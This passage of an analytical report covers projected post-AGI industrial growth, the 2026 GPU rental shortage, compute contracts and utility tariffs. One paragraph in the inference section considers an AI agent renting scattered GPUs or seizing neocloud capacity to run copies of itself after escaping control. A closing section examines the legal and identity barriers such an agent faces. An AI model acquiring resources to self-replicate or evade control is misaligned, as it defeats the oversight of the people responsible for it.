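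This estimate covers only labor and organization, but a tenfold rise in output also needs materials and equipment. Crews that assemble transformers ten times as fast use ten times as much copper and electrical steel. The last factor of two looks too high for the whole world, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers.

For the second stage, they estimate how long it would take the number of robots to double. One method compares the value of factories with the value they add each year. US manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note misprints both as billions). If all that value went into new capital, the capital stock would double in about two years (5.4/2.6). They think superhuman management could cut this to a year or less.

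Their other method estimates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that works three times as many hours as a person, and twice as productively, replaces $240,000 of labor a year and earns back its price in five months. But that money buys a second robot only if a factory has the capacity to build one. Doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years, then shorten it to about one year because AI would also make engineering and management cheaper.

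*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that robots with these returns would attract so much outside capital that, at first, only the speed of building them would limit their growth. Even in this optimistic account, investors would soon have more money than the factories could absorb.

The main text of *The Industrial Explosion* puts the first doubling times on the order of a year, but its appendix concludes more cautiously with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, although solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high. Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make, with doubling times eventually falling to days or weeks. They base the estimate of days or weeks on animals such as fruit flies and rats, so it is weak evidence about the first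 decade.

### An economy that builds its own workers

Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar doubling time from much more detailed data. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminum smelting, for example, lists its purchases of electricity, ore and machining. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

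He replaces the workers in each industry with robots and computing, and assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes. A single industry is enough to show the calculation. Suppose that each dollar of annual output uses up 45 cents of materials and services, needs 10 cents to replace worn-out equipment, and requires 80 cents' worth of plant. The remaining 45 cents can buy new plant, so the industry grows at 0.45/0.80, or about 0.56 a year, and doubles in ln 2/0.56 = 1.2 years. (These inputs are invented for the example.) With many industries, the same balance becomes

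x − Ax − Dx = gBx

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. Per unit of annual output, *A* gives the inputs industries use up, *D* the replacements they need and *B* the capital they require. The left side is the output left to invest, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate *g*. The solution gives the highest growth rate the economy can sustain and the mix of industries that achieves it.

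Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses the 398 industries whose categories match across the tables. It starts from free labor and adds one obstacle at a time. The table converts the series' growth rates into doubling times.

| Obstacles included | Plants at today's hours | Plants running around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| None, with free labor | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
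| Mining and fossil fuels also need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| Delivery takes a month and construction six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People also consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Most of the obstacles have modest effects. Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time in the second row from 1.2 years to 2.1. Consumption has the largest effect, roughly halving the growth rate in the last row. Binder says an economy that reinvests half its output would double every 20 months, but the last row gives two to three years because it also includes the other obstacles. Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth further, since nuclear plants and solar power with batteries need more capital.

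### The first doubling

These rates describe an economy already rebuilt for growth. Machinery is about 1 percent of US output today and would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing mix. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition from today's mix to that one, using 71 broader sectors and a hypothetical planner who chooses where to invest while keeping consumption at today's level.

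Machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity takes longest, since the sector is already large and new power plants need a lot of capital. It can't double in the first two years even if the planner reinvests everything. With round-the-clock operation and no construction delays, doubling takes 2.4 years, and realistic delays raise this to about four. The second doubling takes about two more years.

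Even the people who argue most strongly for an industrial explosion expect years to pass between capable AI and a large increase in physical capacity. Davidson and Hadshar also expect that producing millions of humanoid robots will take years, even after someone develops a perfect one.

Extra money does little to shorten this period in the model. Saving more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make machines and buildings can expand only so quickly. Stripping existing assets for parts would shorten the period by at most a few months, even with unrealistically high recovery of materials. The US has roughly $50 trillion of fixed assets, but most are in use or are things like houses, which are little help in building factories.

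A simpler calculation in the same part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows why the size of the initial investment matters so little. Suppose investors put a share *s* of GDP each year into a separate robot economy, which grows at rate *g* and needs *k* dollars of capital per dollar of annual output. The time until it matches the existing economy is

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/s)

Because *s* is inside the logarithm, large changes in spending have small effects on the date. Investing 13 percent of GDP each year doubles total output in about five years, and investing 0.1 percent, or 1/130 as much, does so in about twelve.

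### If some work still needs people

Binder assumes that this process would start with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost, and says that current systems are not close to it. He argues that AGI could also do physical work. People have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled jobs, including surgery and underwater construction, so in his view what is missing is an AI that can control such machines competently.

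Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is far above the 3.6-fold ceiling that Jones and Tonetti calculate for the same case, largely because they assume everyone stays in their old job. Binder's reply therefore depends on how easily people can change occupations. Most people could start stocking shelves within days, but they would need years of training to repair high-voltage lines.

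A specialized machine or component could cause the same trouble. In the comments on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader suggested that cutting-edge chip production might be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that expanding the industry further could make up for long lead times. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a larger sector.

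A serious weakness of the transition estimate is that its 71-sector model puts turbines in the same industry as farm machinery, so a tractor factory's spare capacity counts as capacity to make turbines. The model can then show machinery output doubling within months while buyers wait years for a turbine. The estimate is more reliable for the economy as a whole than for any one scarce product.

### If people want to consume the output

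*The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that the planner's restraint is unrealistic. Keeping consumption at today's level would require saving over 60 percent of output by the second year and almost 90 percent by the fourth, while US gross private investment is currently about 18 percent of GDP. If people saved at most 30 percent and new capital took a year to come into use, electricity would take almost seven years to double. Lower saving therefore delays the growth by a few years without preventing it.

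Binder expects competition to keep saving high. In his example, two countries start at the same size, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much. This is a good reason to expect military rivals to invest heavily, but a weaker reason to expect it of countries that feel secure. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy a car every other day, and another answered that there is no natural limit to what an arms race can absorb.

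### If governments or queues stand in the way

The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a formula for the effect of delay. If new capital takes τ years to come into use, growth falls from its undelayed rate *r* to the *g* that satisfies

g = r × e^(−gτ)

If *r* is 0.79 a year, the rate for automated plants running around the clock, the economy doubles in 0.9 years with no delay. A half-year delay raises the doubling time to 1.2 years, a four-year delay to 2.6 years, and a ten-year delay to 4.3 years. These figures are the best mathematical support for the claim that frictions slow growth without stopping it, because even if every machine and building took a decade to come into use, the economy would double far faster than it does now.

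The formula assumes that the delay stays the same no matter how much people build, but many institutions work more like a quota. Suppose a grid operator with 100 gigawatts of generation can approve only 10 gigawatts of new plants a year. The first doubling then takes 10 years and the second takes 20, even if there are enough robots to build faster. Growth never becomes explosive unless the operator approves projects faster. An outright refusal is worse for the builder, because waiting doesn't end it.

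In its main scenario, *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that AGI eliminates regulatory delay. It also leaves out the multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers, because they reflect the length of the queue rather than the time needed to build each machine. This is reasonable for long-run growth, since factories for these machines would multiply along with everything else. But in the first few years, buyers would still have to wait in that queue. In the model, an automated economy doubles the total electricity supply in about four years. JLL estimates that a single new data center now waits roughly that long for a grid connection.

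Binder expects regulation to slow the growth but not prevent it. If one US state bans the robots, the build-out moves to a neighboring state, which collects the profits. If the US gives them up and China doesn't, China gains a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the technology, and the temptation would never go away. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, raises the possibility that authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance.

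The argument is convincing for a factory that could operate almost anywhere, but less so for a transmission line that has to cross a particular county or a project that depends on suppliers in only a few countries. A government that welcomes the robots still needs chips and machine tools, and if those countries refuse to sell them, it must first build its own industries to make them.

In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the series. A user who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the tables measure how fast industry could reproduce itself if everyone allowed it to. Binder argues that the incentives of competing governments would lead somebody to allow it, but he offers no comparable data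 on those incentives.

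## Renting GPUs by the hour and by the year

Growth models of an automated economy cover years or decades, but a buyer who needs computing power this month can't wait for new factories or even one new data center, and has to rent GPUs that are already installed. This can take minutes in an ordinary month, but in early 2026 many customers with money to spend found nothing to rent.

### Sellers and terms

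Most sellers are either very large cloud companies (hyperscalers) such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, or smaller firms (neoclouds) such as CoreWeave and Nebius that mainly rent out GPUs. Online marketplaces offer capacity owned by others. Some companies also rent out clusters they built for themselves. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, became one of the largest providers in 2026.

The shortest rentals are spot and on-demand. A spot customer uses spare GPUs at a price that moves with demand, and the provider can take them back at short notice. An on-demand customer pays a posted hourly rate and keeps the GPUs until the work is finished. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) groups both with contracts of under three months. It treats contracts of three months to about three years as a separate category, and smaller AI companies tend to sign these. The largest AI developers reserve whole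 clusters for four or five years.

On-demand rental is the quickest way to get GPUs, but it is a small part of the market. Contracts of six months or more make up most of it, and on-demand customers often get what the contract customers have left. Some buyers face limits however much they offer to pay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, Nvidia has told its cloud partners that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese firms.

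### Why on-demand prices stay fixed

On-demand providers rarely change their prices. They cut them only when too many GPUs sit idle and raise them only when customers are using nearly all of them. Suppose a provider rents out 10,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, and the share in use climbs from 60 to 100 percent before it changes the price. The number a new customer can rent falls from 4,000 to zero while the price stays the same. SemiAnalysis therefore regards utilization as a better day-to-day indicator of on-demand conditions than price.

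When the price does change, it changes in large steps. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that Nebius raised its on-demand rate for the H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on October 1, and for the newer B200 from $7.15 to $8.50. Demand had presumably been building for some time before the increases.

Shortages also lead customers to keep paying for GPUs they no longer need, because they doubt they could find more later. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found that on-demand customers were refusing to give up capacity even after price increases, so fewer GPUs became available just as more people wanted them.

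### The shortage of 2026

In the second half of 2023, a one-year H100 contract cost $2.65 to $3.30 per GPU-hour. Prices fell over the next two years, and by October 2025 the midpoint of the range was $1.70. It then rose 38 percent, to $2.35 in March 2026, although most observers had expected it to fall further as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. On-demand H100s sold out in February and were still sold out in April, when the range for one-year contracts reached $2.10 to $2.70.

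SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory). Half the providers it asked had sold out, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and others divided up their clusters and sublet them. SemiAnalysis arranges rentals, so it benefits when buyers believe they need help finding GPUs.

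Other sources confirm that rents rose, though not always at the same time. World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites the data company Silicon Data, whose H100 rental price rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 by early August. In September, SemiAnalysis' ratings of GPU clouds, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), stated that "GPU supply has gone to zero". In October, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cited figures from another data company, Ornn, showing that rents had risen since January by 35 percent for the H100, 120 percent for the B200 and 160 percent for the H200.

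The market began to cool in the autumn. In late November, SpaceX cut its asking price for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis client note cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Ornn's index for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, had fallen 24 percent since mid-October. Its B200 index had fallen about 9 percent since early November but was still 48 percent above its late-August level. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

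SpaceX was also looking for new tenants for about 50,000 H200s from early 2027, at around $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53. The note said Anthropic, the current tenant, would probably not renew. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that neither company has confirmed this and that Elon Musk denies Anthropic is leaving.

CafeF also cites New Street Research, which thinks the SpaceX price cut brought small customers' prices closer to what large ones such as Anthropic and Google already paid, and doesn't see it as a collapse. If so, small customers had been paying roughly 25 to 55 percent more for similar GPUs.

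For small orders, this premium counts against the view that bottlenecks persist at any price. At the height of the shortage, "sold out" often meant that nothing was available at the posted rate, and customers willing to pay more could still get a few machines. In March, customers competed to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. But a higher bid didn't work everywhere. Most providers told SemiAnalysis that they had no H100s or H200s coming off contract.

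### Why the price indexes disagree

The table compares five measures of the H100's hourly rent.

| Measure | What goes into it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis one-year price | A monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, checked against actual deals | $1.70 in October 2025, $2.35 in March 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hourly prices from clouds and marketplaces, blended with the survey | $2.84 in October 2025, $2.80 in March 2026 |
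| Silicon Data | On-demand rates | Just under $2 in January 2026, nearly $3 by August |
| Ornn | Actual rental deals | Down about 23 percent at one point in early 2026, up 35 percent on January by October |
| Nebius | Its own posted on-demand rate | $3.85 before October 1, 2026, $4.50 after |

One company produces the first two measures, and between October and March one rose 38 percent while the other fell 1 percent. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* suggests why. The composite gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces. If a provider's price is missing for an hour, the calculation uses the last available price for a limited time. It also rejects jumps that look implausible. These rules keep out errors, but they may also slow the index's response to a real shortage. More importantly, a provider with nothing left to rent can keep posting last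 month's price.

The one-year survey avoids that problem because it records privately negotiated terms. But it depends on what buyers and sellers choose to report, and it can't include buyers who found no GPUs to rent, since they have no price to give. None of these measures shows how many GPUs a customer could have rented at the stated price.

Ornn's early dip is harder to explain. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on Ornn's data, says that H100 and B200 rents fell about 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter, just as SemiAnalysis found the market selling out. Different mixes of contract lengths may explain some of the difference. The Russian report also says that rents have risen since January by 54 percent for the H100 and 143 percent for the H200, while Asianet Newsable gives 35 and 160 percent. The Russian report may have confused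 two comparisons, because Asianet Newsable gives 143 percent as the top of a range for how far rents exceed what steady depreciation would predict.

Rental prices also depend on location. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* reports that a buyer in Beijing bid 88,000 yuan a month per H100 server in October 2026. At eight GPUs per server, that is about 15 yuan per GPU-hour, or a little over $2 at seven yuan to the dollar. Nebius charged more than twice as much for on-demand H100s that month. The products differ, since the bid was for 16 to 32 servers by the month and Nebius's price was for one GPU by the hour, but the gap is too large for either figure to serve as a world price.

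### Futures on GPU rents

A futures contract lets a buyer fix a price today for something they will need later. CME Group (2026), a large derivatives exchange, announced in May that it would launch futures on Silicon Data's indexes. In August, it set the launch for October 5, pending approval, with one contract for the H100 and another for the B200, each representing a month's rent. Wong and Graham (2026) report in *The GPU compute index race begins* that other major exchanges are also partnering with index providers.

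The October launch depended on the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator. The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have approval in time. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that by October 29 the regulator had received more than 100 responses to a request for input, and the exchanges were still preparing. Bautzer (2026), in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, reports that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, questioned the long review when the prediction market Kalshi already had a similar product trading.

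Such a contract protects a buyer's budget but doesn't supply any GPUs. Suppose a company plans to rent 1,000 H100s for a month, about 730,000 GPU-hours, and buys futures for those hours at $2.35 per GPU-hour. If the index and the company's own rent both rise to $3.35, the futures pay $730,000, which covers the increase. If every provider has sold out, the company still receives the $730,000 but can't rent the GPUs.

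The hedge also fails if the index and the buyer's rent move differently. Between October 2025 and March 2026, one-year H100 rents rose by 65 cents an hour. A future on SemiAnalysis' composite would have lost its holder 4 cents over the same period. CME chose Silicon Data's index, which rose during 2026. But that index tracks on-demand rates, and most large customers rent on contract.

Futures could still add capacity over several years if they help data center owners borrow. Don Wilson, who runs the trading firm DRW, said in CME's May announcement that the lack of a hedge had held back data center spending. DRW backs Silicon Data, so it would profit from the new market.

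### What a million dollars buys, and what a billion does not

At $2.35 an hour, $1 million buys about 425,000 GPU-hours, enough to run 1,000 H100s for 18 days. At Nebius's posted rate of $4.50, it buys about 222,000, enough for nine days. In normal conditions, a cloud company can fill an order of this size quickly.

A large training run is a different kind of order. Suppose it needs 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's rated peak. The total is

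5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 347 million GPU-hours

At $2.35 per GPU-hour, this costs about $0.8 billion, which several AI companies could afford. But finishing in 100 days, or 2,400 hours, requires about 145,000 GPUs running at once (347 million GPU-hours ÷ 2,400 hours). By the earlier estimate of 131 MW per 100,000 GPUs, those GPUs would need about 190 MW of power.

The next table shows how long the run would take with different numbers of rented GPUs, if every GPU worked at the assumed speed. The total rent at a given hourly price per GPU is the same in each row.

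| GPUs at once | Time to finish | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 620 years | Hard to find in March |
| 1,000 | 40 years | Common in an ordinary month |
| 50,000 | 289 days | SpaceX's H200s, on offer for early 2027 |
| 222,000 | 65 days | SpaceX's Colossus 1, which Anthropic rented in May |

The last row shows that a block of more than 145,000 GPUs can be rented quickly. According to *Musk's SpaceX has rented out access to its supercomputer's 220,000 Nvidia GPUs* (Tom's Hardware), Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 222,000 GPUs and over 300 MW. ActuIA (2026) reports that the capacity was due to be available in less than a month.

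The price was high, at $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Spread over 222,000 GPUs, that is about $7.70 per GPU-hour. The true rate is lower because the fee also covers part of a second site, Colossus II, and some of the GPUs are newer and faster than H100s. At $7.70, the example run would cost $2.7 billion.

The circumstances were also unusual. SpaceX had this much to rent because the cluster had been poorly used. ActuIA reports an effective utilization of 11 percent, which the operator called "embarrassingly low". This could mean that most of the GPUs sat idle, or that busy GPUs did only 11 percent of the work they were rated for. In the second case, a tenant who did no better would need about eight months for the example run instead of 65 days.

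The contract might not last long enough either. According to the filing, either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice, so a tenant could lose the GPUs shortly before a 100-day run finished. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk describes a six-month term, which would be long enough for such a run. Wccftech says SpaceX has a second such agreement, with Google, for $920 million a month from October 2026, which can also be ended on 90 days' notice.

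A buyer therefore can't count on renting 145,000 GPUs at short notice. In 2026 one owner could supply that many, and its customers were two of the richest companies in AI. Ordinary providers rent out their largest blocks, perhaps 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, on four- or five-year contracts. A developer who needs more than that for 100 days has to find a company with an underused cluster, or sign up for years of capacity and use it for only a few months.

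### Scattered GPUs and connected clusters

How useful scattered rented GPUs are depends on the work. Inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, is easy to divide among servers because the requests don't depend on one another. If a model fits on a server with eight GPUs, the 1,000 GPUs in the first example can run 125 copies of it for 18 days, wherever the servers are. Some very large models run best on a rack of 72 closely linked GPUs, but the racks can be far apart. Small training jobs, such as adapting an existing model to a new task, also fit on one server or a few.

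An AI agent that wanted to run more copies of itself could therefore make do with scattered capacity, which is the easiest kind to rent. The agent might also steal capacity. Nanos and colleagues reproduce a September 2026 post by the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who warned that agents that escape control will try to take over neoclouds to run more copies of themselves, and that these companies have limited cybersecurity.

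Training a large new model is much harder to divide. The GPUs work on different pieces of data, or different parts of the model, and exchange results after every step. If the model has a trillion adjustable numbers stored in two bytes each, one full exchange moves two terabytes, which would take about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. But if the 100-day run has 100,000 steps, each step has to finish in 86 seconds. Large clusters meet such limits by giving every server several very fast links and using them in parallel. Some training methods exchange results less often and so can use slower connections, but they usually need more computation to reach the same quality.

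Even a single owner can struggle to connect its own sites. LeoDex's *SpaceX leases Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic after GPU latency issues* reports that SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect the Memphis site with two others more than 10 miles away. LeoDex is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence, but Tom's Hardware reports a related problem inside Colossus 1. The cluster mixes several generations of GPU, and in a synchronized job the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. This reportedly made it unsuitable for training xAI's Grok models. Anthropic is using it for inference.

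## Contracts, credit and identity checks

A cloud company that rents out one GPU loses little if the customer stops paying, because it can rent the GPU to someone else the same day. A company that builds a data center for a single customer spends most of its money before that customer has paid most of the bill. It therefore considers the customer's ability to keep paying as well as the price, and may choose a lower bid over a higher one from a customer that might not last five years.

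### A five-year contract for compute

An offtake agreement is a long-term contract to buy a facility's output, often signed before the facility exists. SemiAnalysis describes compute offtake agreements for blocks of 50 or 100 MW, sometimes larger, usually lasting five years. They are commonly take-or-pay, meaning the customer owes a minimum payment even if it leaves the GPUs idle. The AI developers that sign them strongly influence the choice of storage and networking, so the finished cluster may suit its first tenant better than any other.

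Microsoft signed one of these contracts in November 2025 with IREN, a bitcoin miner that had moved into AI. IREN (2025) valued the contract at about $9.7 billion over five years, for 200 MW of computing equipment in Childress, Texas. Microsoft agreed to pay 20 percent in advance, about $1.9 billion, which covers a third of the $5.8 billion that IREN agreed to pay Dell for the GPUs and related equipment. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reports that the first 50 MW was ready in August 2026, nine months after signing, with the rest due later in the year. IREN already had a 750 MW campus at Childress, which probably spared it much of the usual wait for land and power.

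Microsoft pays about $9.7 million a year per megawatt under the contract. If 50 MW holds around 24,000 of these GPUs, as SemiAnalysis estimates, that is about $2.30 per GPU-hour. SpaceX was asking far more for small clusters a year later, $10 to $12, though rents had risen in between.

The provider accepts a lower price partly because the contract helps it borrow. Lenders will finance a cluster over the same period as the contract, since they can see where the repayments will come from. Their willingness depends on the buyer's credit. Suppose a provider has 50 MW to rent out. A company with excellent credit offers $485 million a year, the rate in Microsoft's contract. A start-up offers 15 percent more, but has a 10 percent chance of failing each year. If it pays at the end of each year it survives, and the GPUs earn nothing after it fails, the provider can expect

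$558 million × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵) ≈ $2.06 billion

over five years, compared with $2.43 billion from the safer customer. The start-up would have to offer about 36 percent more to match it. This example is too harsh for early 2026, when a provider could have found a new tenant almost at once. But lenders worry most about a fall in demand for AI, which would bankrupt start-ups and cut rents at the same time.

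A buyer can make up for weak credit by paying in advance. A start-up that prepaid all five years would be as safe a customer as Microsoft, but at Microsoft's rate it would need $2.4 billion for one 50 MW block. Most buyers instead offer to prepay part of the price. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis found smaller AI companies agreeing to prepay more than 20 percent on contracts of over four years, which had been unusual.

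A weaker buyer can also use a stronger company's credit. A hyperscaler often signs the contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to an AI developer. The neocloud can then borrow cheaply against the hyperscaler's promise to pay, and the hyperscaler keeps part of the revenue. If the developer fails, the hyperscaler still owes the rent, so it has its own reason to choose customers carefully.

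### Long contracts for electricity

Power plants last much longer than chips, and their owners want longer commitments. In a power purchase agreement, a buyer promises to pay for a plant's output for many years, often at a price fixed in advance. In September 2024, Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement with the power company Constellation for the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019. Constellation first planned to restart the reactor in 2028 and later moved the date up to 2027. Even with its strong credit, Microsoft expected to wait about three years for power from a reactor that was already built.

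Under the agreement, the reactor will supply the regional grid rather than Microsoft directly, so each of the company's data centers still needs a connection from its local utility.

Utilities are regulated monopolies whose rates state regulators approve based on the cost of service, so they can't simply sell connections to the highest bidder. *The Potential Costs of AI & Data Centers* (Cappers, 2026) explains why they still want long commitments from data centers. Grid works can take three to eleven years, usually longer than building the data center, so the utility often has to start spending before the customer pays anything. If the customer never arrives, or uses less power than planned, other customers or the utility's shareholders may have to cover the cost.

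A 2026 study by the Brattle Group, a consultancy, and the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG) modeled how adding a 500 MW load to a 3 GW utility area would affect those other customers' rates. Rates fell by around 6 percent in the best conditions and rose by roughly 9 percent in the worst, according to two of the study's authors in Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*. The change depended mostly on whether the grid had spare capacity, whether the new customer used as much power as it had promised, and what the rules made it pay.

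The mechanism, set out in ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, is a comparison of added revenue with added cost. Suppose existing customers pay a utility $1 billion a year and a new data center pays $100 million. If serving it costs $40 million, the others can pay $60 million less, a cut of 6 percent. If it costs $190 million because the utility has to build new lines and plants, the others pay 9 percent more. (These dollar amounts are invented to match the study's percentages.)

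### Ohio's data center tariff

AEP Ohio, the utility serving the Columbus area, stopped accepting new data centers in March 2023, when it expected them to add 30,000 MW of demand. It resumed in July 2025 under a tariff (a set of regulated terms) for data centers of 25 MW or more. The table applies the terms of AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* to the 131 MW needed for 100,000 H100s.

| Requirement | Rule | For a 131 MW cluster |
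|---|---|---|
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000, depending on size | $100,000 |
| Ramp-up | Up to four years, with at least 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of the contracted capacity in successive years | 66, 85, 105 and 118 MW |
| Minimum bill | Up to 85 percent of contracted capacity | About 111 MW, used or not |
| Contract length | Ramp-up plus eight years | Up to 12 years |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract, with an exemption for the strongest customers | $60 million, if minimum charges were $10 million a year |
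| Early exit | From five years after the ramp-up, for three years' minimum charges | After year nine, with a four-year ramp-up |

A customer that has a four-year ramp-up and leaves after year nine pays an exit fee of three more years of minimum charges, which brings the total to the full 12 years. To avoid posting collateral, a customer needs high ratings from both S&P and Moody's and cash worth more than ten times the collateral, or over $600 million in the table's example. A financial sponsor's ratings and cash can count if the sponsor also signs the contract.

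Developers must also own the site or hold a right to it, and Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center* notes that they must repay all construction costs if they cancel or delay by more than a year. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the backers of a rival settlement, but the Ohio regulator adopted the one that AEP Ohio had reached with the regulator's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO, 2025).

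Far fewer projects went ahead under the new terms. AEP Ohio received requests to study 36 sites totaling about 13,000 MW, less than half the demand it had expected (AEP Ohio, 2025). New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that developers had signed contracts for 5,642 MW by February 2026.

AEP Ohio said the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, according to *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (The Marietta Times, 2026) and other outlets. Critics argue that the utility's original projection was too high, and WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that the dispute has reached the state's highest court. Demand first fell from 30,000 to 13,000 MW, when developers only had to control a site and pay a study fee of at most $100,000. No serious developer would refuse those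 terms for a site costing billions, so most of the missing demand was probably speculative, counted twice or already gone to another state. The second drop came after developers had seen the service plans and financial terms, and it may include real projects whose backers lacked the credit or disliked the dates.

Reserved power in Ohio is valuable but almost impossible to sell, so a developer that missed out can't simply buy another customer's place. AEP Ohio lets a customer transfer up to 25 percent of its contracted capacity, but only if the recipient meets the same credit terms and both sides attest in writing that no money changed hands beyond the cost of the transfer.

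Other states are adopting similar terms. Researchers at Berkeley Lab and Brattle reviewed 55 tariffs for large customers. The median minimum contract was 12 years for tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years for earlier ones, according to American Public Power Association (2026). Utility Dive (2026) reports minimums ranging from five years at Entergy Louisiana to 20 in a proposal by El Paso Electric, and finds that exit fees and upfront payment for studies are becoming more common. Ohio has since gone further with an August 2026 order that requires a data center returning to AEP Ohio's default electricity supply to give 180 days' notice and pay the whole cost of the power bought for it, according to The VW Independent's *PUCO issues customer protection order* (2026).

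### Buying the owner

When a buyer can't get a contract or a site, it may be able to buy a company that already has one. The land, permits and grid connections normally come with the company, although some contracts let the other party object.

Constellation expanded its supply of gas-fired power this way by buying Calpine, which owned one of the largest fleets of gas plants in the US. The companies agreed to the deal in January 2025 and completed it in January 2026. Regulators had to approve it, and the Justice Department required the sale of several plants to protect competition. The purchase took a year, which is short compared with the wait for a new gas plant, but it added nothing to the country's total supply.

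The neocloud CoreWeave was less successful. In July 2025 it agreed to buy its landlord, Core Scientific, for about $9 billion in shares. The deal would have given it the data centers it was renting and eliminated billions of dollars in future rent. A major Core Scientific shareholder argued that the price was too low, and in October the shareholders voted the deal down. After nearly four months of trying, CoreWeave was still a tenant. It might have won with a higher offer, but the owners wouldn't sell at a price it was willing to pay.

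### What an AI agent lacks

All these contracts need a party that a court can hold to its promises. No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so an agent can't own a data center or be sued for unpaid rent in its own name. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, does recognize agreements formed by automated programs, but those agreements bind the people or companies using the programs.

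AEP Ohio's terms show that a large seller may require much more than money. To be exempt from posting collateral, a customer needs credit ratings and an audited balance sheet, and an AI agent has neither. Posting collateral could replace the ratings, but the customer on the contract would still need a right to the land.

Banks check identity before a customer spends anything. US rules require them to collect and verify a new customer's name, address and identification number. If the customer is a company, banks must generally also identify its main owners and someone who controls it. An agent can't open an account in its own name, but it can operate one that belongs to a person or a company.

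Cloud companies have had more freedom. They commonly ask for a payment card and a phone number, and often limit how many GPUs a new account can use until staff approve more. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. The rule was not final when the Biden administration left office a year later. It targeted foreign customers, so it would have done little to show whether a person or a program was running an American account.

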